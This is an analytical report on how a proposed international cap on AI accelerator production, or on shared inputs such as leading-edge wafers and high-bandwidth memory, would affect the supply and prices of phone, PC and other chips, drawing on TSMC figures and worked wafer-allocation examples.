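# What a cap on AI chip production would do to consumer, industrial and scientific computing

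## What would a cap on AI chips limit, and what else depends on the same factories?

A cap on AI chip production is a proposed rule that would limit how many AI chips the world's factories may make in a year, or the total computing power of those chips. An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, is a processor built mainly for the matrix arithmetic of modern AI, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. Supporters of a cap want to slow or halt work on the most capable AI systems, each of which takes a very large number of these chips months to train. They focus on factories because so few make these chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, treats new chip production as considerably easier to track than chips that buyers already own.

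No government has adopted such a cap. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has long warned about AI much smarter than people. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, allows for a yearly limit on AI chips.

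AI chips share factories, memory and packaging with the chips in phones, PCs, graphics cards, cars and supercomputers, so a cap could also affect the supply and price of those chips. The size of these spillovers, good or bad, depends on which part of the supply chain the cap restricts.

### From design to server

Engineers first design and test a chip in specialised software (electronic design automation), then send the finished layout to a factory. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) identifies AMD as Nvidia's main competitor among firms that sell accelerators on the open market. Intel sells both accelerators and ordinary processors, and has its own factories. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek design phone processors with the same kind of software, and Nvidia and AMD also design graphics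 cards for games. Designing one chip doesn't use up physical resources needed for another, but most of these firms own no factories, so they compete as customers of the same manufacturer.

That manufacturer is usually TSMC, in Taiwan. A chip factory builds circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers, which are 300 millimetres across, over several months. Factory capacity is measured in wafer starts, each of which is one wafer entering the production line. The number of chips per wafer depends on their size. The processor in Nvidia's H100, the 2022 accelerator commonly used as a reference for comparing AI chips, covers 814 square millimetres, so about 60 fit on a wafer, before subtracting any lost to defects. More than 600 phone processors of 100 square millimetres would fit on the same wafer.

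Factories also differ by generation, or node. The leading-edge nodes are TSMC's 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm families. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips (the main processors) for AI, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a similar figure. According to the institute's 2025 account, most AI chips came from versions of the 5 nm node, which probably only two or three plants support. Phone processors, PC processors and graphics cards come from the same families of nodes. Every leading-edge production line needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes them.

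Most chips in cars and industrial machines come from mature nodes, roughly 28 nm and above. TSMC makes them in its older plants, as do firms such as GlobalFoundries, UMC and Infineon. These lines don't use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. A plant needs a complete, qualified set of equipment and constant adjustment to run at all, so an idle 5 nm line could not simply switch to making engine controllers for cars. A cap on accelerators would affect these chips mostly indirectly.

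Memory comes from different factories than processors. DRAM is the working memory of computers, phones and cars. Accelerators use a special form called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several layers of DRAM stacked right beside the processor. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) counts only three producers of HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The same three make most of the world's ordinary DRAM, so making HBM for AI uses capacity that could supply memory for products without accelerators.

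Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the HBM stacks in one module. TSMC calls its main version CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. Some supercomputer and networking chips also use it. Phones and laptops mostly use other kinds of packaging, so AI chips compete less with consumer goods at this step than at any other manufacturing step.

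In the last step, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble the modules into servers with ordinary processors and DRAM, storage and networking gear. These companies also build phones and laptops. Assembly space is easier to add than chip factories, but each AI server adds to demand for the ordinary components inside it.

Electric power for data centres was the usual constraint on AI in 2024 and 2025. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that chip production is becoming the tightest constraint in 2026, a year in which five large technology companies plan almost $700 billion of capital spending, most of it on AI infrastructure. A cap would therefore apply to shared production lines where AI firms already want more capacity than they can get.

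### Accelerator caps and input caps

A cap can limit finished AI chips or the inputs used to make them. In this report, an accelerator cap limits the number or computing power of finished AI chips and leaves other chips unrestricted. An input cap limits something that AI chips share with other chips, such as the total supply of leading-edge wafers or high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

A cap on accelerators and a cap on inputs can have very different effects. Suppose, hypothetically, that the world's leading-edge factories start 100,000 wafers a month, of which 40,000 become accelerators and 60,000 become everything else. An accelerator cap that halves AI output frees 20,000 wafers, which other buyers can take up or the factories can leave idle. An input cap of 80,000 wafers removes the same 20,000 from the total but doesn't determine which buyers lose supply. If AI firms outbid everyone, they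 keep their 40,000 and the makers of phones, PCs and graphics cards lose a third of their supply. An input cap meant to slow AI therefore needs an allocation rule or a carve-out, meaning an exemption or a reserved supply for civilian chips, buyers or uses.

The effects also depend on which input is capped. A limit on total wafers would affect almost every advanced product. A limit on HBM or CoWoS capacity would mainly affect accelerators, along with some scientific and networking hardware, and might even free up production lines for ordinary memory.

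A cap on AI chips needs a unit of measurement. Counting chips is simple, but it rewards makers for putting more computing power into each one. The usual alternative is to measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide it. Scher and colleagues set one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of those operations. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Dividing TPP by the relevant area of the chip gives its performance density, about 19 for an H100. These units suit AI better than science, because much scientific simulation needs double-precision (64-bit, or FP64) arithmetic, which AI seldom uses.

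### Who proposes a limit, and in what words

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers production. It would set up monitoring of AI chips from the factory, including HBM, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips reach data centres that governments have declared. Four of its paragraphs would restrict output or trade.

Under Paragraph 2, plants where tracking "is not feasible or implemented" would stop making AI chips until the treaty's technical body accepted the monitoring. The halt covers only AI chips, so a plant that also makes phone processors could keep making them.

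Under paragraph 7 of the draft treaty, the Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips" to keep any country from accumulating enough capacity to quit the treaty and race ahead. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus, so either could block a limit. The draft gives no number, but the limits are meant to allow the replacement of ageing chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". Even that could take up a lot of factory space. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Assuming each lasts five years, replacement alone would take about 4 million chips a year.

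On its face, paragraph 7 caps accelerators, but paragraphs 5 and 6 also cover trade in non-AI chips. Paragraph 5 would bar members from selling "non-AI advanced computer chips", or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the treaty without authorisation. Paragraph 6 leaves the same trade free among members. The draft defines an advanced chip as one made on a 28 nm process or better, which includes the processors in practically every modern phone and PC and a fair number of car chips. The trade restriction could affect a phone maker in a country outside the treaty more than the cap would.

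A cap could also affect other chips less obviously, through manufacturing equipment. Paragraph 4 would require the council's consensus for any transfer of AI chip manufacturing equipment, even between members, and the definition includes lithography, deposition and etching tools, which are also used to make phone processors. Paragraph 6 leaves equipment for non-AI chips unrestricted, so a lithography machine bound for a factory that makes both kinds of chip seems to fall under both rules. The draft leaves the detailed equipment list to an annex that nobody has written. Article VIII would also restrict research on "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips", and phones and PCs rely on the same advances. If the parties read these clauses broadly, the treaty would act in part as an input cap.

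The other proposal with an explicit production limit comes from people around PauseAI, a campaign group. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that could stop training runs above a set amount of computation. Its legal measures include production quotas, export controls and licensing schemes. Rule-makers would first decide who may use AI computing and how many chips firms may produce or sell. Licences and customer checks would block violations in advance, and supply-chain audits would look for cheating afterwards. A separate technical measure, offline licensing, would build the permission to operate into the chip itself. The paper calls the production measure "semiconductor production controls and quotas". Semiconductors include all chips, so this could mean a cap on AI chips or a broader one, although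 the paper's focus on large AI training runs suggests the narrower cap.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found chip production caps only in these two. The others rely mostly on tracking, inspection and control over how people use the chips. Koopmanschap also co-wrote the Compute Pause Button, so if anything he would be likely to notice a cap in another proposal.

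A newer proposal would have factories stop making chips that can train new frontier models and switch to inference-only chips, which run existing approved models. More than two dozen researchers published a working paper on this "hardwired pause" in early October 2026, and some of them summarised it in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the paper, told Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years. Fithian bases his case for enforcement on the scale of training. He estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips four to six months to train.

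The pause might free little factory space for other chip buyers, because the inference-only replacements also need wafers and nothing in the summary limits their number. Chips with an approved model's weights built into the circuit might need less high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which would ease demand for memory more than demand for wafers. The proposed measures also include controls on advanced lithography machines and rare earths, which are used to make other chips too.

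In *AI 2040* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises a verification system in which each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of the plan, adds that chip factories would register with their government and accept inspections, and that AI companies would work under a common limit on computing power. These measures would not limit how many AI chips the factories may make.

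The only production limit in Plan A applies to consumer hardware. Plan A estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together, could train one frontier model, though nobody could do that in secret today. If output of consumer hardware seemed on course to reach about twice its current level, the plan would consider a cap-and-trade system for ordinary consumer chips, a redesign that makes them useless for AI training, or both. At present growth rates, that point would come in the mid-2030s.

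The group's proposals for the United States alone don't limit chip production either. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers four options: a temporary pause on improving frontier models, minimum shares of compute for outside customers and for published safety work, a limit on the capability of models that companies may use to automate AI research, and a ceiling on assessed risk. All four govern what companies do with chips they already have.

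*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, goes further than a cap and argues for shutting the factories outright. It claims that consumers would mainly lose AI, since phones and laptops have barely improved in the past decade. That is a fair point about quality, but the supply of devices could still fall, because the factories on the closure list also make the processors in today's phones, and older plants would need enough spare capacity to replace that output.

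### What governments have done

Governments limit where AI chips may go, but factories may still make as many as they can sell. US export controls restrict shipments of AI chips and advanced manufacturing equipment to dozens of countries. According to Astral Codex Ten, US rules from January 2026 also require chipmakers to verify their customers and submit chips to an outside laboratory for performance testing. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are backing a bill that, according to the Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. If passed, the bill would cut demand for AI chips but not limit their production. Nautilus notes that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

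### Effects on other chips

No proposal found so far explains in detail how its limit would affect other chips. Scher and colleagues come closest, saying that monitoring AI chip production would have "relatively small spillover effects". They argue that inspectors can easily tell an AI chip from a smartphone chip made by some of the same processes, because current AI chips have a lot of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication.

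This claim is plausible for monitoring, because an inspector can count accelerators without interfering with the phone processors on the next line. It does not apply to a cap, which would change how many wafers and how much memory AI firms buy, even if inspectors could easily tell the chips apart. The same notes discuss a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback in case monitoring fails. They list the lost value of those chips in permitted AI applications as its cost, but do not cover whether phone, PC or car makers would gain or lose.

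## Would a cap raise or lower the price of other chips?

An accelerator cap would probably make other chips cheaper or easier to get, at least for a few years. An input cap would probably make them scarcer and more expensive unless governments reserved some of the supply for civilian buyers. Both effects occur because factories can't add much capacity quickly, so AI firms and everyone else compete for a nearly fixed number of wafers. Over five years or more, a cap would also change how much chipmakers invest, which is harder to predict.

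### Why supply is nearly fixed

A chipmaker can't quickly make many more wafers when prices are high, because it first needs a cleanroom, the dust-free hall that houses the machines, and then the machines. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expect a lack of cleanroom space to keep TSMC from fully meeting demand for its 3 nm family (N3) for about two years. In October 2026 TSMC added another 3 nm plant to its plans, and it expects volume production there in the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's investor call.

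Existing plants have some slack. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei said the company was converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm and sharing capacity among its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines. These gains look small beside the shortfall. Wei estimated in November 2025 that advanced capacity was about three times short of what major customers planned to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand* (2025). But customers may exaggerate. Wei told investors in July 2026 that he discounts their forecasts because they add up to more than the real demand.

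When buyers want more chips than the factories can make, sellers can raise prices or ration the supply. TSMC relies heavily on rationing. Wei said the company works with customers to divide up the wafers and doesn't suddenly raise prices fourfold or fivefold, because its customers could not survive that. Memory makers have let prices rise much further. Wei joked that he envied a memory company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 86 percent, when TSMC's was 67.7 percent. The same degree of shortage can therefore lead to long waits for processors and steep prices for memory.

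AI buyers have the advantage under either system. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC gives them clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. Accelerators are large and need complex packaging, so each order brings in more money. AI also accounts for most of TSMC's growth, while the phone and PC markets are saturated. Economists call it crowding out when one group's demand reduces the supply left for another group whose own demand has not changed. Companies that can't get enough N3 wafers have to keep selling older products for longer or move their designs to the newer 2 nm family.

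### A worked example

Suppose the world's leading-edge factories can process 100 wafers, of which AI accelerators take 60 and all other chips take 40.

An accelerator cap that halves AI's wafers frees 30, so the supply available for other chips rises from 40 to 70.

Suppose instead that governments adopt an input cap that cuts the total from 100 wafers to 70. If AI firms outbid everyone, they keep all 60 of theirs and the supply for other buyers falls by three quarters, from 40 to 10. If the factories cut every customer by the same 30 percent, AI firms get 42 wafers and other buyers get 28. Other buyers keep their 40 only if the government reserves that supply for them.

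| Rule | Wafers for AI | Wafers for other chips | Wafers the rule forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Accelerator cap that halves AI | 30 | up to 70 | 0 |
| Input cap of 70, AI outbids others | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Input cap of 70, equal percentage cuts | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| Input cap of 70, with 40 reserved | 30 | 40 | 30 |

With 40 wafers reserved, the input cap leaves AI firms with 30, as the accelerator cap does, but it also prohibits the production of 30 wafers that phone and PC makers could have bought. For civilian buyers, the accelerator cap is therefore at least as good as any version of the input cap. Governments might prefer an input cap if they found it easier to count total wafers than to classify every chip, but civilian buyers would be worse off. The reservation would also work only if AI firms could not get hold of the reserved wafers.

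The example does not account for growth in AI's share. Suppose capacity rises to 120 wafers next year and that, without a cap, AI firms would take 90 and leave 30 for everyone else. Freezing AI at its present 60 would leave up to 60 for other buyers without reducing AI firms' current supply. Chiam and colleagues' model projects that AI's share of N3 output will rise from just under 60 percent in 2026 to 86 percent in 2027, so even a freeze could make a considerable difference.

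### From wafers to prices

A change in wafer supply can affect the price of a phone or laptop in two ways. Factories may charge more or less per wafer, and device makers may pass the difference on. Separately, if there are too few chips to build all the devices people want, sellers can raise prices until demand falls to match supply.

The cost of the wafer itself adds little to the price of a phone. Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Apple-TSMC*, another SemiAnalysis report, use $18,000 as the price of a leading-edge wafer from Intel. At that price, and with about 600 phone processors on each wafer, the silicon in one processor costs about $30 before accounting for defects, less than 4 percent of the price of an $800 phone. If the phone maker passed on the whole increase, a 43 percent rise in the wafer price would add $13 to the price of the phone, and a doubling would add $30.

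A shortage can cost buyers much more. If other buyers get 28 wafers instead of 40 and have no older chips to use, they can build 30 percent fewer devices. How far prices rise depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. With a constant elasticity ε, the new price is the old price multiplied by (40/28)^(1/ε). With an elasticity of 1, the price rises 43 percent, or about $340 on the $800 phone. With an elasticity of 2, it rises 20 percent, or about $160. Most of that money would be a scarcity premium, which the chip factory, the device maker and the shop would share according to their bargaining power. If other buyers got only 10 wafers, the price would at least double at either elasticity.

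These are upper limits, because device makers would adapt. They could sell last year's models for longer or use chips from older nodes, and they would put scarce wafers into their most expensive products. A company that sells $1,000 phones can absorb a doubled wafer price more easily than one that sells $300 laptops, so cheaper devices would probably disappear from shops first.

An accelerator cap could not lower prices by nearly as much. Even if the factories gave the wafers away, the $800 phone would cost only $30 less. If the price elasticity of demand is between 1 and 2, people would buy roughly 4 to 8 percent more phones, which would use two or three of the 30 freed wafers. Most of the rest would have no immediate buyer.

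An accelerator cap helps other buyers more if AI demand has already left them short. If they would buy 50 wafers at today's prices but can get only 40, the cap would free up the missing 10 and remove any premium the shortage had added to device prices. The relief therefore depends mostly on how much AI is crowding out other buyers when the cap begins, whereas an input cap could do harm even without an existing shortage.

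The elasticities here are assumptions, and the wafer market offers only loose evidence of the real ones. According to Chiam and colleagues, phone companies placed their 2026 orders expecting unit sales to grow by a few percent. By March there were signs of a decline of more than 10 percent, as expensive memory raised phone prices. Consumers clearly respond to prices, but the forecast doesn't include a matching figure for the price rise, and the weak economy may explain part of the fall. TSMC blamed both component prices and the economy for its consumer customers' difficulties.

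An accelerator cap could help consumers most by freeing capacity to make memory. The scenarios in Chiam and colleagues' report imply that HBM makes up about 9 percent of the DRAM bits that buyers want in 2026. Since a bit of HBM takes up three times the wafer capacity of a bit of ordinary DRAM, halving HBM output would free enough capacity to make ordinary DRAM equal to about 13 percent of total demand, or nearly half of what consumer devices use. The estimate is rough because it assumes that memory makers could fully convert the lines, and server owners would also bid for the freed memory. It still suggests that a cap would affect consumers much more through memory than through the few dollars of silicon in a phone processor.

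A phone also needs both a processor and memory. In 2026 extra 3 nm wafers would do little for a phone maker that could not afford DRAM. An accelerator cap that reduced demand for HBM as well as processors would ease the shortages of both wafers and memory. A wafer cap with reserved civilian supply would ease the memory shortage only to the extent that it reduced the number of accelerators.

Mature nodes have less of a shortage for a cap to relieve. Wei said in July that the main shortages there were in AI-related chips, particularly the power management chips that data centres need in large numbers. Demand for most other mature chips was not especially strong. A cap would free some power management capacity but do little for products that already have enough chips.

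### How quickly lines and designs can change

The worked example moves 30 wafers from one group of buyers to another overnight, but factories need months to finish a wafer. The easiest transfer is within one node, because a phone company with a working N3 design can order more N3 wafers when an AI firm orders fewer.

Chip designs take longer to move than manufacturing tools. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple would have to spend $2 billion to $5 billion on redesign and requalification to move its main chips from TSMC to another manufacturer, and would sell inferior products for two to three years in the meantime. Moving between two TSMC nodes avoids some of that work but still requires new circuit layouts and test chips. Few firms would do this to get cheap wafers unless they expected the cap to last. Apple's orders are known three years in advance, so much of the phone industry's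 demand for 2028 is already planned.

Some of the freed capacity has no obvious civilian use. Advanced packaging is the clearest case. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. A cap would end that shortage, but phone makers would gain almost nothing from the spare CoWoS lines, because TSMC packages Apple's phone processors with a different method, InFO, on separate lines. Apple might gain later, because Kundojjala and colleagues expect some of its future high-end computer chips to compete with AI chips for the same 3D packaging equipment.

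The harm from an input cap would arrive faster than the relief from an accelerator cap. Factories can stop processing new wafers the day a limit takes effect, and device makers would run short once they had used up their stocks and the wafers already in production. Relief depends on new orders, and sometimes new designs. A government that capped inputs before arranging the civilian reservation would therefore cause a shortage in the meantime.

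### AI buyers can turn to uncapped chips

AI firms that cannot buy as many accelerators under a cap could spend the money on uncapped chips that do some of the same work, such as graphics cards, ordinary server processors or accelerators designed to fall just below the legal definition. In the worked example, if AI firms lose 30 wafers of accelerators and buy 20 wafers' worth of these substitutes, other buyers gain 10 wafers instead of 30. If AI firms bought mostly one product, such as high-end graphics cards, its usual customers could end up worse off than before the cap.

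This effect is difficult to predict, partly because a cap could raise or lower demand for server processors (CPUs). TSMC says that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, are increasing the need for CPUs in AI data centres. Each AI server contains CPUs, so fewer accelerators would mean fewer of those. But firms that could not buy enough accelerators might shift some work to CPUs. Because CPUs are made on the same leading-edge lines as accelerators, PC makers would get more wafers if demand for server CPUs fell and fewer if it rose.

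If the cap counts chips, companies would have an incentive to build bigger ones, which would leave less capacity for other buyers. Suppose the number of accelerators halves but each uses 50 percent more wafer area. In the worked example, AI's use would fall from 60 wafers to 45, freeing only 15. The effect on memory could be larger. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra will carry about four times as much HBM as Rubin. Half as many accelerators with four times the memory would need twice as much HBM, so a cap on chip numbers could make the memory shortage worse.

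A cap on total computing power would remove much of the incentive to build bigger processors, but it would not directly limit memory or stop AI firms from buying uncapped chips. Regulators could cover more kinds of chip, but each addition would bring more civilian products under the cap. An accelerator cap that covered every capable graphics card and server processor would start to work like an input cap, and would likewise need to reserve supply for civilian buyers.

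### Who would pay for the next factories?

All of this assumes a fixed number of factories. Over a longer period, chipmakers decide how many to build, and much of the money for them now comes from AI. People who expect a cap to harm ordinary chips argue that phones and PCs benefit from factories and research that AI buyers pay for.

TSMC's accounts support the first part of that argument. Its high-performance computing category, which includes AI accelerators along with many PC and server chips, brought in 57 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and smartphones brought in 30 percent, according to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). A year later the shares were 68 and 21 percent, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Total quarterly revenue had risen 41 percent in dollars by then, to $46.7 billion. Smartphone revenue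 therefore stayed at just under $10 billion a quarter, while high-performance computing revenue grew from about $19 billion to $32 billion and accounted for nearly all of the increase.

Capital spending has grown with revenue. TSMC spent about $41 billion in 2025 and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. It left that budget unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). In July the company said that 70 to 80 percent of the 2026 budget would go to advanced processes. When an analyst asked the reason for the increase, Wei said it was all related to AI, but he later added that tool prices had also risen. Banks forecast spending of as much as $90 billion in 2027.

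TSMC's capital spending is about a third of its revenue in both 2025 and 2026. If a cap halved its revenue from high-performance computing, its total revenue would fall by about 34 percent. Capital spending would drop to about $41 billion, its 2025 level, if it stayed at the same share of revenue. This estimate overstates the direct loss, because high-performance computing includes many chips that are not for AI and TSMC could sell some of the freed wafers to other customers. But it may understate how much managers would cut spending, because they build new factories to meet growth in demand and might build very few while existing ones stood idle.

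One argument against this view is that phones paid for earlier generations of chip technology. In 2013 TSMC committed $10 billion to 20 nm capacity for a single customer, Apple. Kundojjala and colleagues credit Apple with driving $60 billion to $80 billion of leading-edge investment between 2014 and 2020, and estimate that it took more than half of the initial output of each new node from 20 nm on. Smartphones made up 46 or 49 percent of TSMC's revenue in early 2020 (the report gives both figures). TSMC spent $98 billion on capital equipment and buildings from 2019 to 2022, almost all of it before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to Chiam and colleagues, annual spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

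That history shows that the industry can develop new nodes without AI accelerators, but not that it could do so at today's pace. Each new generation costs more, TSMC now pays inflated prices for tools, and the phone market is no longer growing as it was when Apple's orders began. Fewer customers would also share the cost of research, which came to more than $8 billion at TSMC in 2025. The most likely loss for phones and PCs is a longer wait between generations.

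How much they would lose also depends on what the AI money buys. TSMC's A16 process, a 1.6 nm version of its 2 nm technology, suits the power needs of data-centre chips, and Kundojjala and colleagues expect phone makers to skip it. Spending on CoWoS packaging lines does little for phones either. But TSMC designed its next full generation, A14, for phones as well as data centres, and promises that it will use 25 to 30 percent less power than the 2 nm process at the same speed, so phone users would notice a delay. A14 should enter volume production in 2028, and TSMC says a new node now takes five to seven years to go from development to full production. A cap that began in 2027 would therefore come after most of the work on A14, and its main effect on research would appear in the generations of the 2030s.

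Before then, a cap would probably cause a glut. According to 张, TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide, and it would have little reason to abandon those near completion. Once a factory is running, its owner is better off selling wafers at any price above the cost of materials, power and staff than leaving the machines idle. Phone, PC and graphics card makers could negotiate lower prices while the surplus lasted.

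TSMC would also slow its newer projects. Wei said that the timetable for the company's $100 billion of additional investment in Arizona depends on the market. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told AFP that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed their spending (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026). Memory makers cut production and investment sharply when their market collapsed in 2022 and 2023.

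How long the surplus would last depends on its size and on how fast demand from other buyers grows. In the worked example, those buyers start with 40 wafers and have 70 available. They would fill the extra capacity in about six years if their demand grew by 10 percent a year, and in more than eleven if it grew by 5 percent. A shortage of today's kinds of chip would therefore be years away. But a chipmaker that waited for the surplus to disappear before resuming work on new processes would be several years late with them. Civilian buyers could have plenty of cheap 3 nm chips but wait longer for anything better.

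An input cap would affect investment differently. It would make wafers scarce, so factories could charge more for each one and might earn as much from 70 wafers as from 100. They would have money to invest but could not expand. If the cap counted wafers, the obvious use for the money would be research into denser chips, since each wafer would then yield more of them. The A14 process, for example, fits nearly 20 percent more circuitry into a given area than the 2 nm process. An input cap could therefore keep process research going, but AI chips would also gain from the extra density, and regulators would have to lower the wafer limit every few years to keep it effective.

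The way governments introduced a cap could matter as much as its type. If they announced an accelerator cap a year in advance, AI firms would have good reason to buy as many accelerators as possible before it began, and other buyers would face a worse shortage until then. If chipmakers expected the cap to last only a year or two, they would probably keep their factories and research teams in place. They would find it harder to plan around a cap of uncertain length, because a 3 nm plant takes years to build and longer to pay for itself.

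## How do phone and PC processors compete with AI chips for wafers?

Phone and PC processors compete with AI chips mainly for wafers from TSMC's 3 nm family, N3. Phone and PC makers bought most of that capacity until 2025, but AI firms now buy more than half of it. A cap on AI chip production would probably free more N3 wafers than phone and PC makers could use in the first year. The packaging lines it freed would help them much less.

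### How AI buyers came to dominate 3 nm

TSMC first earned revenue from N3 wafers in 2023, mostly from phone and PC chips. According to Chiam and colleagues, the first version, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the improvement it offered. Orders grew once TSMC introduced N3E, a cheaper version that needs far fewer extreme ultraviolet lithography steps. Apple uses N3 for the processors in recent iPhones (A17 to A19) and Macs (M3 to M5). Qualcomm uses it for the Snapdragon 8 Elite, and MediaTek for its Dimensity phone processors and some car and PC chips. Intel uses it for its Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors, even though it has its own factories.

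Most AI accelerators were a generation behind. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, uses a version of the 5 nm process. Google and AMD switched to N3 first, and Nvidia followed in 2026 with Rubin, as did Amazon with Trainium3. Other data-centre chips also moved to N3, including Nvidia's Vera server processor and the switches that connect its GPUs.

TSMC had not built enough N3 lines to meet demand for phone, PC and AI chips. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said TSMC has historically not added capacity to a node once the node reached its target. It is making an exception for N3 because of AI, and new plants are due to start volume production in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028. Without AI demand, phone and PC makers would probably not have got this extra capacity, but they might not have needed it.

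In the March 2026 model by Chiam and colleagues, AI uses just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, including the server processors and networking chips that go with accelerators. Most of the rest in 2026 goes to phone processors and CPUs, with phones alone using 437,000 wafers.

These are one firm's model estimates, and TSMC doesn't publish figures that could confirm them. They roughly fit a separate estimate of capacity. TechNode (2026), citing supply-chain sources, puts N3 capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, or about 2 million a year. Phones would take a little over a fifth of that capacity.

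On that basis, buyers outside AI get about 800,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If AI takes 86 percent in 2027 and capacity stays the same, they get 280,000. Even if TSMC expands N3 by a quarter, they get 350,000, fewer than phones alone use in 2026. Chiam and colleagues attribute part of the drop to existing plans to move phone processors to 2 nm, so phone makers would give up some of those wafers by choice.

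### What TSMC's own figures show

Chiam and colleagues report that AI customers get priority, but Wei said in April that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". Both could be accurate, because a company that allocates wafers according to long-term commitments can apply the same rule to every customer and still give most of the wafers to AI firms, which commit to buying more.

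TSMC reports revenue by node and by product type, but not by the two combined. In the table, the figures for the first two quarters of 2026 come from TSMC, and those for the third come from Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). Node shares are percentages of wafer revenue, and product shares are percentages of total revenue.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
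|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 nm | 25 | 30 | 33 |
| 5 nm | 36 | 33 | 28 |
| 7 nm | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| High-performance computing | 61 | 66 | 68 |
| Smartphones | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The shares of 3 nm and high-performance computing rose together, which is consistent with AI firms buying most of the additional N3 wafers. In April, Wei named high-performance computing and AI when asked which applications were driving N3 demand.

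However, phone companies are spending about as much as before. Multiplying the smartphone share by total revenue gives about $9.3 billion in the first quarter, $8.8 billion in the second and $9.8 billion in the third, when Apple usually builds up stocks of new iPhones. Phone companies may still be getting fewer wafers if prices have risen or if more of their orders are for expensive 2 nm wafers.

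Most of TSMC's wafers are not part of this competition. The company shipped 4.476 million wafers in the third quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). At TechNode's higher estimate, N3 lines make about 525,000 wafers a quarter, or 12 percent of that total, yet they bring in a third of wafer revenue. Most phone chips aren't made on the newest lines either. Wccftech cites an estimate that 33 percent of those produced in 2026 use TSMC's 3 nm or 2 nm processes. AI affects cheaper phones mainly through memory.

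### How many wafers would a cap free?

Chiam and colleagues calculated that if phone companies gave up a quarter of their 437,000 N3 wafers, about 109,000, TSMC could make roughly 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips. They treat phones as the most likely source of extra wafers for AI because phone demand is weakening.

If 109,000 wafers make 0.7 million Rubin GPUs, a cap that cut Rubin production by a million GPUs would free very roughly 150,000 wafers, nearly a month of TSMC's entire N3 output. At 600 phone processors per wafer, that is enough for about 90 million phones, before allowing for defects. Making a million fewer TPU v7 chips would free only about 73,000 wafers, so the effect of a cap that counts chips would depend on which chips it removed.

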